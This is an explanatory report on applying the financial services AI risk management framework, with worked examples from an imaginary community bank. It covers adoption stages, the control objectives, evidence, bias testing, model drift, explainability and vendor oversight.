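| Business impact | Fraud scores influence which payments the bank holds | Evolving |
| Governance | A one-page policy and no committee for AI | Minimal |
| Deployment model | Three separate tools, one of which faces customers | Evolving |
| Third-party AI use | Vendors supply everything, including a tool in daily payment operations | Minimal or Evolving |
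| Organisational goals | Fewer fraud losses and fewer routine calls, with no plan to spread AI further | Minimal |
| Data sensitivity and criticality | The fraud tool processes customers' card payments | Evolving |

None of the bank's answers reaches Embedded and at least three reach Evolving, so the bank is at the Evolving stage, with 193 objectives. Some of these placements are judgement calls, because KPMG describes the stages by business impact, technology and scalability, not separately for all six dimensions. But the bank would still be at Evolving if third-party use or organisational goals moved up or down one stage.

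FTI Consulting gives the example of a similar bank, which has a customer chatbot and ChatGPT for all employees but no fraud scoring. It considers both Minimal and Evolving and recommends Evolving as the conservative choice, because even one employee who uses ChatGPT with customer data could expose the bank to more risk than its governance reflects. The chatbot alone might rule out Minimal, since KPMG describes that as a stage without customer-facing AI.

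If the imaginary bank then buys a model that approves or declines small-business loans of up to $50,000, business impact and data sensitivity both rise to Embedded, because lending is a critical function and loan applications contain sensitive financial data. The bank then takes on the remaining 37 objectives. It would probably move up to Embedded even if a loan officer made the final decision, because KPMG's description of Evolving excludes AI from critical business decisions.

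The bank is otherwise unchanged, with four vendor tools and a one-page policy. KPMG summarises the Embedded stage as AI that is "widely integrated across the organization", which hardly describes this bank. But because any one statement is enough, the bank is placed in the same stage as a multinational with hundreds of models.

If someone changed a setting in the processor's software so that the fraud tool blocked suspicious payments automatically, AI would be making autonomous decisions with sensitive data, which is also part of KPMG's description of Embedded. The bank could then go from 193 objectives to 230 without buying anything.

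### Adoption and maturity

The questionnaire's adoption stages mainly reflect how much a firm relies on AI, and more can go wrong at a higher stage. Many commentators mistakenly say that the questionnaire measures "maturity", which is how well an organisation does something. FTI Consulting writes of four maturity levels, Waldman of maturity stages, and Lauck of a maturity scoring system with which banks can judge whether their controls are adequate. The mistake has practical consequences because a higher maturity score means better performance. A director who hears that the bank has reached the top level of maturity may take it as praise, even if the bank got there by buying a loan model that nobody has tested.

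The confusion has some basis in the questionnaire, because governance is one of its six dimensions. If a statement for one of the higher stages describes firm-wide AI policies, a careful bank that wrote such policies before it bought much AI could end up in that stage.

*Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) presents a maturity model based on the NIST AI RMF. An evaluator scores a company on 60 statements about what it does, such as "we regularly evaluate and document bias and fairness issues related to our AI systems", or on nine broader topics to save time. Each statement or topic gets a score from 1 to 5, based on coverage, robustness and input diversity. Coverage is how much of the topic the company deals with. Robustness is whether it does the work regularly and systematically, with trained people and enough resources. Input diversity is how widely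 it consults people inside and outside the company. The evaluator rates each of the three as low, medium or high, for one, two or three points, and converts the total to the 1-to-5 score.

| Total points | 3 | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The imaginary bank's score for measuring the harm its AI might do can rise while its adoption stage stays at Embedded. At first, the bank tests the loan model for bias but not for security, tests only when someone remembers, and consults nobody outside the compliance team. Medium coverage, low robustness and low input diversity give it four points, for a score of 2. A year later, trained staff test for every listed problem on a fixed schedule and consult a few borrowers, which gives the bank eight points and a score of 4.

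Firms can appear to manage AI much better than they actually do, which is a good reason to measure appearance and practice separately. Dotan and colleagues cite research in which 76% of large companies reported in 2022 that they had made commitments on AI ethics, employed staff for it or promoted the subject publicly. Only 9% reported documenting their data and models, and 2% kept a log of incidents.

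They acknowledge that two evaluators using their model may score the same evidence differently, and that a company can score well on its processes while its systems still treat people unfairly. The FS AI RMF does consider the quality of governance. Once a bank knows its stage, it compares its existing controls with the objectives in the Risk and Control Matrix, and FTI Consulting treats the gap as the bank's work plan. A board can learn much more about the bank's maturity from the size of that gap than from its stage.

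### One stage for every use

The questionnaire assigns one stage to the whole firm, although risks differ greatly between uses of AI. When the imaginary bank bought its loan model, the whole firm, including the chatbot that gives opening hours, was placed in the Embedded stage. A sensible compliance officer would apply the additional objectives mostly to the loan model, but the stage doesn't indicate where to focus them.

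In its reply to the Financial Stability Board, the Cyber Risk Institute welcomed the idea that a firm should scale its risk management to its size, the speed of its transactions and the importance of the particular use. An adoption stage reflects the importance of a use only roughly, because it depends on whichever of the firm's uses ranks highest. Dotan and colleagues let an evaluator score each AI system separately and then combine the scores.

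Assigning one stage to a firm, rather than one to each of its AI tools, makes some sense. KPMG explains that the framework treats AI as a risk to the whole enterprise, and a bank needs only one acceptable-use policy and one process for vetting vendors, however many tools it has. A small bank would also find it tedious to answer the questionnaire separately for every tool. A single stage works less well for testing and monitoring, because a loan model needs more of both than a chatbot does.

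### Tools that a bank overlooks

FTI Consulting points out that the framework's steps are in an awkward order. A firm needs at least a rough inventory of its AI to complete the questionnaire, but the framework doesn't call for building one until after the firm has classified itself, under a requirement with six control objectives.

AI inside purchased products is especially easy to miss, because a vendor may add it to a product the bank has used for years. In the example, the fraud scores come with the card processing service the bank pays for. If a similar bank had no chatbot and forgot about the fraud scores, it would list only the staff assistant and classify itself as Minimal. It would then skip 67 objectives, some of which may well concern the fraud tool.

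Staff can also use AI without telling anyone. The Cyber Risk Institute calls this "Shadow AI" and warns that it can persist despite technical controls. Waldman advises firms to include in the inventory hidden uses and AI in vendors' products. That is good advice, but to list hidden uses, a firm has to find out what its employees do, and they are more likely to answer honestly if they don't expect to get into trouble.

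A bank with a complete inventory still has to grade itself. FTI Consulting describes the questionnaire as subjective and expects people in the same firm to disagree about the answers. A manager who would have to carry out the extra work has a reason to call a doubtful case Minimal rather than Evolving. FTI Consulting, which sells help with the framework and so has a reason to favour the higher stage, recommends leaning towards it so as not to miss essential controls. That advice is reasonable when the doubt concerns customer data or lending, but 67 more objectives are a lot of extra work if the doubt is only about whether a drafting tool is "critical".

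Dotan and colleagues ask evaluators to give evidence and reasons for every score so that others can check it. A bank could do the same with little effort by writing a sentence or two for each dimension and naming the tools it considered. An auditor who thinks the fraud scores influence critical decisions could then challenge that answer.

### The case for staging

The Cyber Risk Institute defends the stages mainly as a way to spare firms needless work. In the U.S. Treasury Department's announcement, Josh Magri, the institute's chief executive, said that guidance tailored to stages of adoption would make the framework useful to both community banks and multinationals. In its reply to the Financial Stability Board, the institute makes a similar case for proportionality in general, arguing that small institutions should not be "crushed by compliance costs" meant for large ones. American Banker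 also describes the advantage of sorting controls by stage as keeping banks from wasting resources on controls that don't yet apply to them.

The stages shorten the list of objectives most for firms that use little AI. A firm at the Initial stage can leave out 209 of the 230 objectives, a firm at Minimal 104, and a firm at Evolving 37. Without stages, a bank whose staff only use an AI assistant to draft letters would have to work through all 230 to find out which ones it could ignore, and many small banks would probably give up.

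The stages depend on how a firm uses AI, which is only loosely related to its size. All 230 objectives apply to the imaginary community bank because it uses one purchased loan model, while 126 would apply to an insurer a hundred times larger that used AI only for internal memos.

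## How the matrix turns NIST's outcomes into control objectives and evidence

Once a firm knows its adoption stage, it moves on to the Risk and Control Matrix, which lists the 230 control objectives. The matrix keeps the three levels of NIST's framework (function, category and subcategory) and adds the control objective as a fourth. In its reply to the Financial Stability Board, the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) presents this fourth level, with its sample controls and evidence, as the practical part that NIST's framework lacks.

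NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) warns that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". Waldman considers the lack of a checklist a strength, but he thinks it is also why many financial firms struggle with the framework.

### The columns

The table below follows the description by KPMG.

| Column | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Function | Govern, Map, Measure or Manage |
| Category | A group of related outcomes within the function |
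| Subcategory | One outcome, in NIST's wording |
| Control objective | What a firm should do to reach the outcome |
| Risk statement | What could go wrong otherwise |
| Trustworthy-AI principle | The one of NIST's seven characteristics that the objective mainly serves |
| Adoption stages | The stages at which the objective applies |
| Implementation guidance | Suggestions for getting started, suited to the firm's stage |

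The first four columns form a hierarchy in which every entry has an identifier, a name and a description. For example, GV-1.1.1 is the first objective under subcategory 1.1 of Govern.

The other columns let a firm filter and group the objectives. A compliance officer at a bank in the Minimal stage can use the stage column to hide the 104 objectives that don't apply yet. A risk manager can group the rest by risk statement and add the statements to the bank's existing list of risks. KPMG notes that a firm may reword them to fit.

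The principle column is less reliable for filtering because the matrix links each objective only to its primary principle, even though several may apply. Suppose an objective calls for testing whether a loan model predicts defaults equally well for men and women. The test concerns both reliability and fairness. If the matrix lists the objective under reliability, a fair-lending officer who filters for fairness won't see it.

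### Where the financial sector added the most detail

KPMG gives the number of objectives under each function. Those totals are easier to interpret alongside the number of categories and subcategories NIST had already written.

| Function | NIST categories | NIST subcategories | Control objectives | Objectives per subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 6 | 19 | 81 | 4.3 |
| Map | 5 | 18 | 47 | 2.6 |
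| Measure | 4 | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Manage | 4 | 13 | 43 | 3.3 |
| All | 19 | 72 | 230 | 3.2 |

The sector added by far the most detail to Govern. If the partnership had spread its objectives evenly over NIST's subcategories, Govern would have about 61 instead of 81, and Map and Measure together would have about 22 more than they do. (This assumes that the matrix keeps all 72 subcategories, as KPMG's description suggests.)

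KPMG says that a subcategory generally has three to five control objectives, but some subcategories in Map and Measure must have fewer. Three each would total 54 objectives in Map and 66 in Measure, more than either function has. Some Govern subcategories have more than five. FTI Consulting counts six under GV-1.6, which covers the AI inventory, and cites an objective numbered GV-1.1.6, so GV-1.1 must also have at least six.

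The emphasis on governance suits an industry that buys much of its AI. A community bank can't redesign a vendor's model, but it can decide who approves the purchase, what goes into the contract, and what staff may use the tool for. NIST had also left more to add in Govern. Govern 1.1 covers all of the law on AI in one eleven-word sentence, while Measure 2 alone divides testing into 13 subcategories, including separate ones for security, privacy and fairness. The lower ratio for Measure therefore doesn't mean that the partnership neglected testing.

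The distribution of objectives affects how a board should read a progress report. Govern contains 35% of the objectives, and a bank can probably meet many of those largely by writing documents and assigning responsibilities. One objective on monitoring a loan model may take more work than ten on policy, so a report that counts completed objectives will make a bank with good policies and little testing look further along than it is.

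### One objective from top to bottom

KPMG uses GV-1.1.1 to show how the levels fit together. The descriptions below are paraphrases.

| Level | Identifier and name | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Function | GV, Govern | The organisation has a culture of managing risk |
| Category | GV-1, Establishing Key Policies & Processes | Policies and practices for mapping, measuring and managing AI risks exist, are transparent and work in practice |
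| Subcategory | GV-1.1, Legal & Regulatory Compliance | The organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI |
| Control objective | GV-1.1.1, AI Legal, Regulatory, & Policy Integration | The organisation identifies the laws, regulations, contracts and sector requirements that apply, builds them into its policies, procedures and operations for AI, and verifies that it still complies as they change |

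In the original, the category and subcategory repeat NIST's text word for word. The control objective is new and usefully widens the subcategory to include contracts. Suppose the licence for a bank's staff AI assistant forbids using it to assess anyone's credit. A loan officer who asks the assistant whether an applicant looks creditworthy breaches the licence, even if the bank's lawyers have correctly listed every law on AI.

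A bank could arguably satisfy NIST's subcategory by keeping a thorough legal memo on file. Under GV-1.1.1, the bank also has to apply the memo's contents in its policies and daily operations, and check them again when the law changes.

However, the control objective is closer to NIST's guidance than CRI's account implies, because NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions. The Playbook's *Govern* section advises organisations to keep up with the legal requirements of their industry, align risk management with them, and train staff on the legal points that affect AI. It also lists questions to address in documentation, such as whether anyone has reviewed the system for compliance. GV-1.1.1 doesn't mention training, but it is firmer on contracts and on changing daily operations. The bigger differences are that the Playbook doesn't sort its suggestions by how much an organisation uses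 AI, and that it provides questions where the FS AI RMF provides examples of evidence.

The framework's own examples for GV-1.1.1 are in its Control Objective Reference Guide. The table below is an illustration and doesn't reproduce them. It assumes that the imaginary community bank from the discussion of adoption stages has bought its small-business loan model.

| Possible control | Evidence that it exists | Evidence that it works |
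|---|---|---|
| A register of the laws, contract terms and supervisory documents that affect the bank's AI, with an owner for each | The register | Entries made soon after each new rule, and an outside lawyer's check for omissions |
| A review of the register before the bank buys or changes an AI tool | A blank approval form | Completed forms, including one that stopped or altered a purchase |
| A procedure for changing letters, settings and staff instructions when a rule changes | The written procedure | A letter that staff changed before the rule took effect |
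| A quarterly test of loan decisions against the register | The test plan | Results, errors and corrections |

To see why the last two columns differ, suppose a state passes a law requiring lenders, from 1 July, to tell applicants when AI helped decide on their loans. In March, a bank's compliance officer enters the law in the register, names the head of lending as its owner, and notes that it affects the loan model but not the chatbot. In May, the head of lending rewrites the refusal letter to include the notice. In August, an auditor reads 50 recent letters and finds the notice in 46. The other four came from a branch still using the old template. The bank deletes the template, sends four corrected letters and repeats the test in September.

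The register and the procedure existed throughout, and both would have looked fine to someone who read only the documents. Only the sample of letters showed that the procedure had failed at one branch. A file that records the auditor's result and the repair is also more convincing than four years of tests that found no failures.

The law firm Taft Stettinius & Hollister's summary, *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), describes a neighbouring objective, GV-1.1.3, under which a firm sets up procedures, including audits and impact assessments, to validate that its AI systems comply with the law. This overlaps with the last part of GV-1.1.1, so the bank could sensibly use the August test for both objectives and record it once.

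### The Reference Guide, the Guidebook and the Quick Start Guide

The Control Objective Reference Guide is the longest of the framework's documents, at more than 400 pages according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). For each of the 230 objectives, the guide explains the definition and scope, then gives five example controls and four examples of "effective evidence". In total, it contains 1,150 example controls and 920 examples of evidence.

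The Guidebook is the user manual. Its first section contains the adoption questionnaire with instructions, and its second gives an overview of the matrix. Five appendices cover NIST's trustworthy-AI principles, abbreviations, a glossary, the framework's references and further source material. A firm therefore receives two lists of terms, the Guidebook's glossary and the AI Lexicon. A bank that copies a definition into a policy should note which list it came from.

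KPMG names some of the main references, which are a mixture of law, standards and advice:

- the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law in the EU
- ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI
- SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk management
- guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank regulators coordinate their examinations
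- guidelines on AI risk from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator
- a toolkit for AI in the public sector from the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)
- NIST AI 600-1, the profile for generative AI, which KPMG's diagram mislabels as the AI RMF 1.0
- the CRI Profile, the institute's earlier framework for cybersecurity.

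This breadth helps a multinational bank that is already subject to several of these regimes. A bank that operates only in Ohio benefits less, and it shouldn't assume that an objective reflects a duty under US law, because the objective may have come from the EU or Singapore. The references also go out of date. For example, US supervisors revised their guidance on model risk two months after Treasury released the framework.

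A bank with one staff assistant and a part-time compliance officer would be wise to read the Quick Start Guide before the Reference Guide.

### From working group to roadmap

KPMG sets out five steps for using the framework. A firm first assembles a working group from technology, risk and compliance, the business units that use AI, and senior management. At a community bank, this group may be four people, one of whom also negotiates with vendors. The group completes the questionnaire and then carries out a gap analysis, comparing the firm's current practices with the control objectives. It writes a roadmap from the gaps, setting the order and timing of the work, and uses the Guidebook and the Reference Guide to carry out the roadmap.

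KPMG recommends that a firm include the objectives for the stage it wants to reach as well as those for its current stage. Schneider Downs' *Navigating the Cyber Risk Institute's Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* similarly describes a firm assessing its current position, defining a target, and closing the gap in steps. The imaginary bank has good reason to look at the 37 additional objectives before it buys the loan model, since the purchase will move it from Evolving to Embedded. If it waits until afterwards, it may find that it needed something from the vendor that it could have obtained while negotiating the price.

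Part of the bank's gap analysis might look like the table below. FTI Consulting gives the identifiers and subjects of the last three objectives. The bank's answers are illustrative.

| Objective | What the bank has | What is missing | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.1.1, laws and contracts | A list of banking laws | The terms of its AI vendors' contracts | Add them before signing for the loan model |
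| GV-1.2.3, acceptable use | A one-page policy that forbids staff to enter customer data | A list of the tools that staff may use | Add the list this month |
| GV-6.1.1, choosing AI vendors | A standard vendor review | Questions about training data | Put them to the loan model's vendor |
| MS-2.4.1, monitoring in production | A monthly total of fraud losses | A count of honest payments held by mistake | Ask the card processor for the figure |

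The roadmap should order work by the size of the risk. A bank at the Embedded stage that worked through the matrix in numerical order would complete 128 Govern and Map objectives before it tested anything. NIST advises organisations to put governance in place first, but they can then carry out the other functions in whatever order is most useful. In the example, the missing count of wrongly held payments probably deserves attention before most of the policy work, because the tool's mistakes may affect customers while they are standing at a till.

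### Examples used as a checklist

The matrix lists five controls and four pieces of evidence under every objective, and a busy compliance officer may simply copy them. The imaginary bank, with 193 objectives, would then have 965 controls and 772 pieces of evidence. If each piece of evidence took an hour to collect and had to be renewed every quarter, collection alone would occupy about one and a half full-time employees. Much of that effort would go into controls that overlap or suit a different kind of firm.

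Copying could also leave gaps. The bank's fraud tool has a setting that lets it block payments automatically. The most useful control for that setting is probably an alert when someone changes it, and a guide for the whole financial sector is unlikely to mention such a specific alert.

KPMG says the examples are illustrative and that no firm should read them as a guarantee of satisfying regulators or auditors. It advises firms to judge whether each example suits them and to weigh the value of any evidence against the cost of producing it. That is sensible advice, but CRI has described the same material in stronger terms. In its reply to the Financial Stability Board, CRI promotes the framework's "clear evidentiary expectations" for financial institutions and their regulators. FTI Consulting likewise refers to the evidence an assessor would expect. A cautious bank will probably act on the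 stricter description. It can protect itself with little effort by writing down, for each objective, which control it chose and why that control suits its systems.

Loose terminology makes the problem worse. Taft Stettinius & Hollister and Schneider Downs both call the 230 objectives "controls", and FTI Consulting at one point calls the subcategory GV-1.6 a control objective. The number of controls a firm needs could be well above or below 230, because a single vendor review might satisfy several objectives, while GV-1.1.1 could require all four controls in the illustration.

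### When a policy passes for evidence

A policy is the easiest evidence to produce, and assessors often start with it. HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, has a requirement similar to GV-1.1.1, under which a company assesses an AI system's legal compliance before deployment and at least once a year afterwards. The HITRUST assessor first checks that a policy exists, and an unwritten one can count. This is a reasonable first step if the assessor then examines what the company does, but a bank that used only this step in its own review would learn almost nothing about its AI.

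A policy that nobody follows would also fall short of the matrix's own wording, because the category above GV-1.1.1 repeats NIST's condition that policies on AI risk be "implemented effectively".

Lowenstein Sandler expects examiners to ask who owns a control, which system enforces it, and what shows that it works. The firm argues that a bank's position is weaker if its answers are in a policy binder instead of a system log. It wants banks to build controls into the automated pipelines that test and release their software. For example, a pipeline could block the release of any credit model that had not passed a bias test, and record each blocked release in the log.

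The argument is strong for a bank that builds its own models, but the imaginary bank has no such pipeline. Most of the logs of its AI tools are on its vendors' computers, so it would need a contract that lets it see them. A log can also mislead, because it may show that the fraud tool sent an employee an alert at 9:04 without showing whether the employee read it. Logs are of little use for GV-1.1.1, because no software records that a lawyer overlooked a new statute. The sample of refusal letters is better evidence, although somebody has to read the letters.

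### What existing controls can cover

FTI Consulting calls the framework a heavy lift. It says the work involves the board and the governance, legal, compliance, technology, vendor management and human resources functions, and that many institutions aren't yet organised to do it. A bank already has controls for cybersecurity, vendors, models and privacy. If it built a separate set for AI, two departments might send the same vendor separate questionnaires and record different answers.

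KPMG describes the framework as a supplement to a firm's existing risk management, and Taft Stettinius & Hollister quote CRI calling it "complementary to existing risk frameworks". CRI also says it has mapped the framework to two others that firms may already use, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the CRI Profile, so that a firm can extend its current assessments to AI without creating a "redundant, siloed control mechanism".

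The CRI Profile is the financial sector's version of the Cybersecurity Framework. American Banker's *Banks get new federal guidance on AI cyber risks* reports that the Profile condenses more than 2,500 expectations from the Federal Reserve, the OCC, the FDIC and other agencies into a short set of statements that a firm can check itself against. A bank that uses the Profile already has evidence on matters such as system access and incident response, and it can reuse some of it for AI. But American Banker reports that nearly 50 institutions use the Profile, and the US has more than 4,000 banks, so the link to the Cybersecurity Framework will be more useful to most firms. Lowenstein Sandler says the framework can also work alongside SOC 2, a type of auditor's report that many technology vendors already give their customers.

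Mappings of this kind identify where two documents cover the same subject, but a control written for one may not satisfy the other. For example, NIST's table comparing its AI framework with ISO/IEC 42001 matches Govern 1.3, on deciding how much risk management a system needs, with the standard's clauses on assessing and treating AI risks. A bank that follows those clauses has done part of the work for Govern 1.3, but it still has to check whether its assessments reflect its own tolerance for risk.

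Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which maps NIST's AI framework to a general catalogue of controls, is more informative because it labels the type of match. It classifies NIST's Govern 1 as a subset of one control in the catalogue's chapter on AI, which means that the control covers everything in Govern 1. It also classifies Govern 1 as intersecting with two more general controls, which means that they overlap only in part. A bank could add the same labels to its gap analysis. For example, its standard vendor review might cover a chatbot vendor's finances and security but not whether the vendor trains its model on customers' questions. The review would then only intersect with the objective on choosing AI vendors, and the bank would miss the gap if it marked the objective as covered.

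Firms therefore save the most work where AI adds little to an old risk, such as weak passwords or a vendor's insolvency, and the least on failures that older software didn't have, such as a chatbot inventing a fee waiver. A vendor's SOC 2 report may thoroughly cover who can log in to the chatbot without showing whether its answers are true.

The mapping to NIST's AI framework also needs upkeep, because NIST is revising the framework and could change the numbering the matrix uses. FTI Consulting cites GV-3.2.1, an objective on human supervision of AI. It belongs to a NIST category that opens with workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, a subject the AI Action Plan lists for removal. If NIST dropped the category and renumbered the rest, GV-6.1.1 in a bank's records might correspond to Govern 5.1 in the new text. NIST could just as well reword the category and leave the numbers alone. A bank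 that gives its controls their own identifiers and keeps the matrix's numbers in a separate column would need to update only that column.

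## What the control objectives ask of a firm, and what they leave out

The 230 control objectives cover an AI system from the day a firm lists it to the day the firm switches it off. KPMG cautions that the framework isn't a complete list of AI risks or controls. The framework is most useful for problems that a single firm can fix itself or through its contracts, and less useful for AI agents, very fast cyberattacks, and failures that hit many firms at once.

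### Inventory and ownership

According to FTI Consulting, the control objectives on the AI inventory, under Govern 1.6, cover issues ranging from unapproved software to risk across the whole portfolio. Vixio, a company that tracks financial regulation, says in *Regulatory Influencer* (2026) that firms are to record each system's business purpose, data sensitivity and regulatory impact.

A list alone is weak evidence, because it can't show which tools are missing from it. Better evidence would be a record that someone compared the list with vendor invoices, software licences and network traffic, then added whatever was missing. The imaginary community bank might find its fraud scores this way, if the card processor's bill lists them. Otherwise it could go years without testing a tool that delays customers' payments.

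Each system also needs an owner. According to Vixio, the Reference Guide suggests responsibility matrices, which are tables that name who does a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult or inform. It also suggests a formal procedure for escalating unresolved problems. Suppose a validator finds that the loan model handles self-employed applicants badly, but the compliance officer thinks the technology team is fixing it while that team waits for instructions from compliance. With a working escalation procedure, the bank could show that the problem reached a named executive after 30 days, and what that executive decided.

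Under Map 4.1.1, a firm documents how it identifies and manages legal risks, including those from privacy, intellectual property and service providers, according to Taft Stettinius & Hollister's summary in Illinois Lawyer Now. Under Map 4.1.3, the firm tells the relevant people about those risks and about changes in the law. A dated message to the head of lending would be simple evidence of this. Without this communication, the person who sets up the loan model may never see the legal advice.

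### Data quality, provenance and consent

According to Lowenstein Sandler, the data objectives cover lineage tracking (a record of where data came from and what happened to it), documentation of training data, removal of identifying details, and cross-border transfers.

Suppose a vendor trained the bank's loan model on records of old loans in which a clerk had entered missing revenue figures as zero. Many of those businesses were healthy and repaid. The model would learn that a business with no revenue is a fairly safe borrower, and might approve one that really has none. With a lineage record, the vendor can trace the error and retrain the model without the faulty entries. Without one, the bank would know only that some scores look odd. For each dataset, the bank should be able to show the source, the date, the permission to use it, and any changes. The Data Nutrition Labels from the same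 partnership could record much of this information.

Two objectives in the Taft summary concern privacy. Under Measure 2.10.1, a firm examines a system's privacy risks at the start, documents the results, and sets up ways to manage incidents such as data breaches. Under Measure 2.10.3, it sets up procedures for tracking people's consent to the use of their data and handling requests to exercise their rights. FTI Consulting also cites Govern 1.1.6, which covers how long a firm keeps data, and considers it relevant to staff use of ChatGPT.

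For example, a customer agrees in January that the bank may use her account history to improve its models, and withdraws her consent in June. The bank has to find her records in its own training files, in the file it sent to the vendor, and in any copies the vendor made. A signed form shows only that she once agreed. To show that it stopped using her data, the bank needs a log of each use, the date she withdrew, and the vendor's confirmation that it deleted the copies. (The bank would still keep the account records that the law requires it to keep.)

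Deleting a customer's records doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them. Lowenstein Sandler warns that regulators may order a firm to destroy a model trained on improperly obtained data. It recommends designing models for "machine unlearning", the removal of particular data without retraining from scratch. One way is to split the training data into ten parts, train a small model on each, and average their scores. To remove one customer, the developer then retrains only the small model that used that customer's data.

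Lowenstein Sandler says that adding such a design later is often infeasible. This is a serious concern for a large model that takes weeks to train, but much less so for a simple credit score, which a vendor can refit in an afternoon if it kept the training data.

### Fairness and harm to customers

Lowenstein Sandler describes the FS AI RMF as fundamentally a consumer protection framework and lists bias testing and adverse impact analysis among its elements. An adverse impact analysis compares a system's outcomes for different groups. If the loan model approves 300 of 500 applications from businesses owned by men (60%) and 90 of 200 from businesses owned by women (45%), the ratio of the rates is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Many analysts investigate further when this ratio falls below 0.8, a rule of thumb borrowed from US employment law.

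A ratio of 0.75 doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may differ in debt or revenue. The bank would next compare similar businesses, then look for a model that predicts defaults equally well with a smaller gap. The bank's evidence should include the test, the explanation it found, and any change it made. The test guards against a model that looks accurate overall but treats one group badly.

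Bias tests find only the differences someone thought to test for. Under Map 5.2.2, a firm consults the people concerned and makes plans to detect, prevent and reduce adverse impacts. The bank might learn from a local business association that campsites and ice cream shops look insolvent every winter. A comparison by race or sex would probably not reveal this.

If the model has already turned down some of these businesses, the bank has to find them before it can correct the decisions. Lowenstein Sandler argues that this depends on clear ownership and traceable decisions. The bank would need the inputs, the model version and the result for every application from December to March. If it had kept only the refusal letters, it would have to reopen every file.

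### Testing and monitoring

According to Lowenstein Sandler, the objectives on model development include documentation, independent validation and drift detection. Validation is independent when the people who check a model did not build it and will not earn a bonus from its launch.

Drift is a decline in performance as conditions change. In its first year, the loan model might predict a default rate of 3% when the actual rate is 3.1%. Then a local factory closes, and the actual rate rises to 6% while the model still predicts 3%. No test before launch could have found this, so the bank also needs to monitor the model in production, which is the subject of Measure 2.4.1. Because defaults take months to appear, a sensible bank would also watch for missed first payments. It should be able to show what limit it set for these figures in advance and what it did when they crossed it.

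Generative systems need a different kind of testing because they can give different answers to the same question. In its reply to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the Cyber Risk Institute (CRI) recommends continuous monitoring, checks that outputs are consistent, and spot-checks by subject experts.

The arithmetic supports this advice. If the bank's chatbot gives a wrong answer about overdraft fees 1% of the time, a tester who asks once has a 99% chance of seeing no error. The tester has to ask about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If customers ask the question 10,000 times a month, about 100 answers will be wrong.

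ZwillGen considers poor records a more common compliance failure than poor technology. Firms often can't show what they decided, who decided it, or what testing they relied on. In a survey of banking leaders by the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton, only 18% were fully confident that they could pass an independent review of their AI controls within 90 days. This suggests that many banks doubt their own evidence, though Grant Thornton sells help with such controls, and low confidence isn't the same as failing a review.

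### Explanations, or tests instead of explanations

Under the framework, the riskier a system is, the more explainable a firm has to make it, according to Lowenstein Sandler. A bank would therefore require its loan model to be more explainable than a tool that sorts emails. The bank also has to decide who needs the explanation, a question that the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, treats as essential in a 2025 report on explainable AI.

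For models that can't meet a demanding standard, CRI would use what it calls compensating controls to support the testing, monitoring and documentation it prefers.

| CRI's control | Possible use for the loan model |
|---|---|
| Validation of inputs and outputs | Reject an application that lists negative revenue |
| Benchmarking | Compare the model's decisions with those of the bank's old scoring formula |
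| Staged deployment | Run the model on past applications, then on 5% of new ones |
| Strict limits | Use the model only for loans of up to $50,000 |

There is a good argument for this approach. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective. An explainable model may also be less accurate. Suppose a complex model wrongly refuses 40 of every 1,000 creditworthy applicants and a simpler one refuses 50. A bank that insists on the simpler model then denies loans to ten more people in every 1,000 who would have repaid them. *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, accepts that supervisors may need to recognise a trade-off between explainability and performance.

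The case for requiring reasons is that a model can test well across a group of applicants and still wrongly refuse one of them. If an employee types an applicant's revenue as $18,000 instead of $180,000, the input looks valid and the model may work as intended. The applicant can spot the mistake only if the bank tells her that it refused her because of low revenue. US law already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Reasons also help a bank judge whether a model will keep working. For example, a model that relies heavily on wages from one factory can pass every test but become unreliable when the factory closes.

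CRI's approach may also conflict with supervisors' existing rules. *Managing explanations* finds that many of the guidelines on models don't mention explainability but assume it in their provisions on documentation, validation and independent review. Banks would struggle to meet these provisions with complex models, especially models bought from vendors.

*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), a study that draws on interviews with twenty finance professionals, adds regulation, budgets and response time to accuracy and explainability as considerations. A fraud tool has to score a payment while the customer waits at the till, so a slow explanation method is no use then, though the bank could run it later if the customer complains.

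CRI's approach seems reasonable for fraud scores, because the bank can quickly release a payment that it held by mistake. It's much weaker for refusing loans. A compromise is to let the model approve applications but send every likely refusal to a loan officer. The officer would have to assess the file herself, because she couldn't give the applicant a reason based on a score of 540 alone.

### Vendors

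The framework has many objectives on vendors. The descriptions of the ones listed below come from Taft's summary and FTI Consulting, and the evidence and failures are illustrative.

| Objective | Subject | What the bank could show | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 6.1.1 | Choosing AI vendors by security, privacy, due diligence and contract terms | A comparison of vendors, with reasons for the choice | The chatbot vendor trains its model on customers' questions |
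| Govern 6.1.5 | Documenting the risks of third-party AI | An entry for each vendor's tool in the risk register | The bank and the vendor each think the other is managing a risk |
| Govern 6.2.3 | Service level agreements | Agreed limits for wrong answers as well as downtime | The chatbot is always available and often wrong |
| Manage 3.1.5 | Monitoring third-party AI risks and compliance with contracts | Quarterly figures and the bank's follow-up | The vendor breaks a promise and nobody notices |

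ZwillGen lists monitoring metrics such as data quality, model accuracy, security incidents and compliance. The framework's documents also cover "fourth parties", the companies a vendor relies on. A bank could require its chatbot vendor to disclose which company supplies the underlying language model, and keep the right to end the contract if the vendor switches to a supplier the bank doesn't accept.

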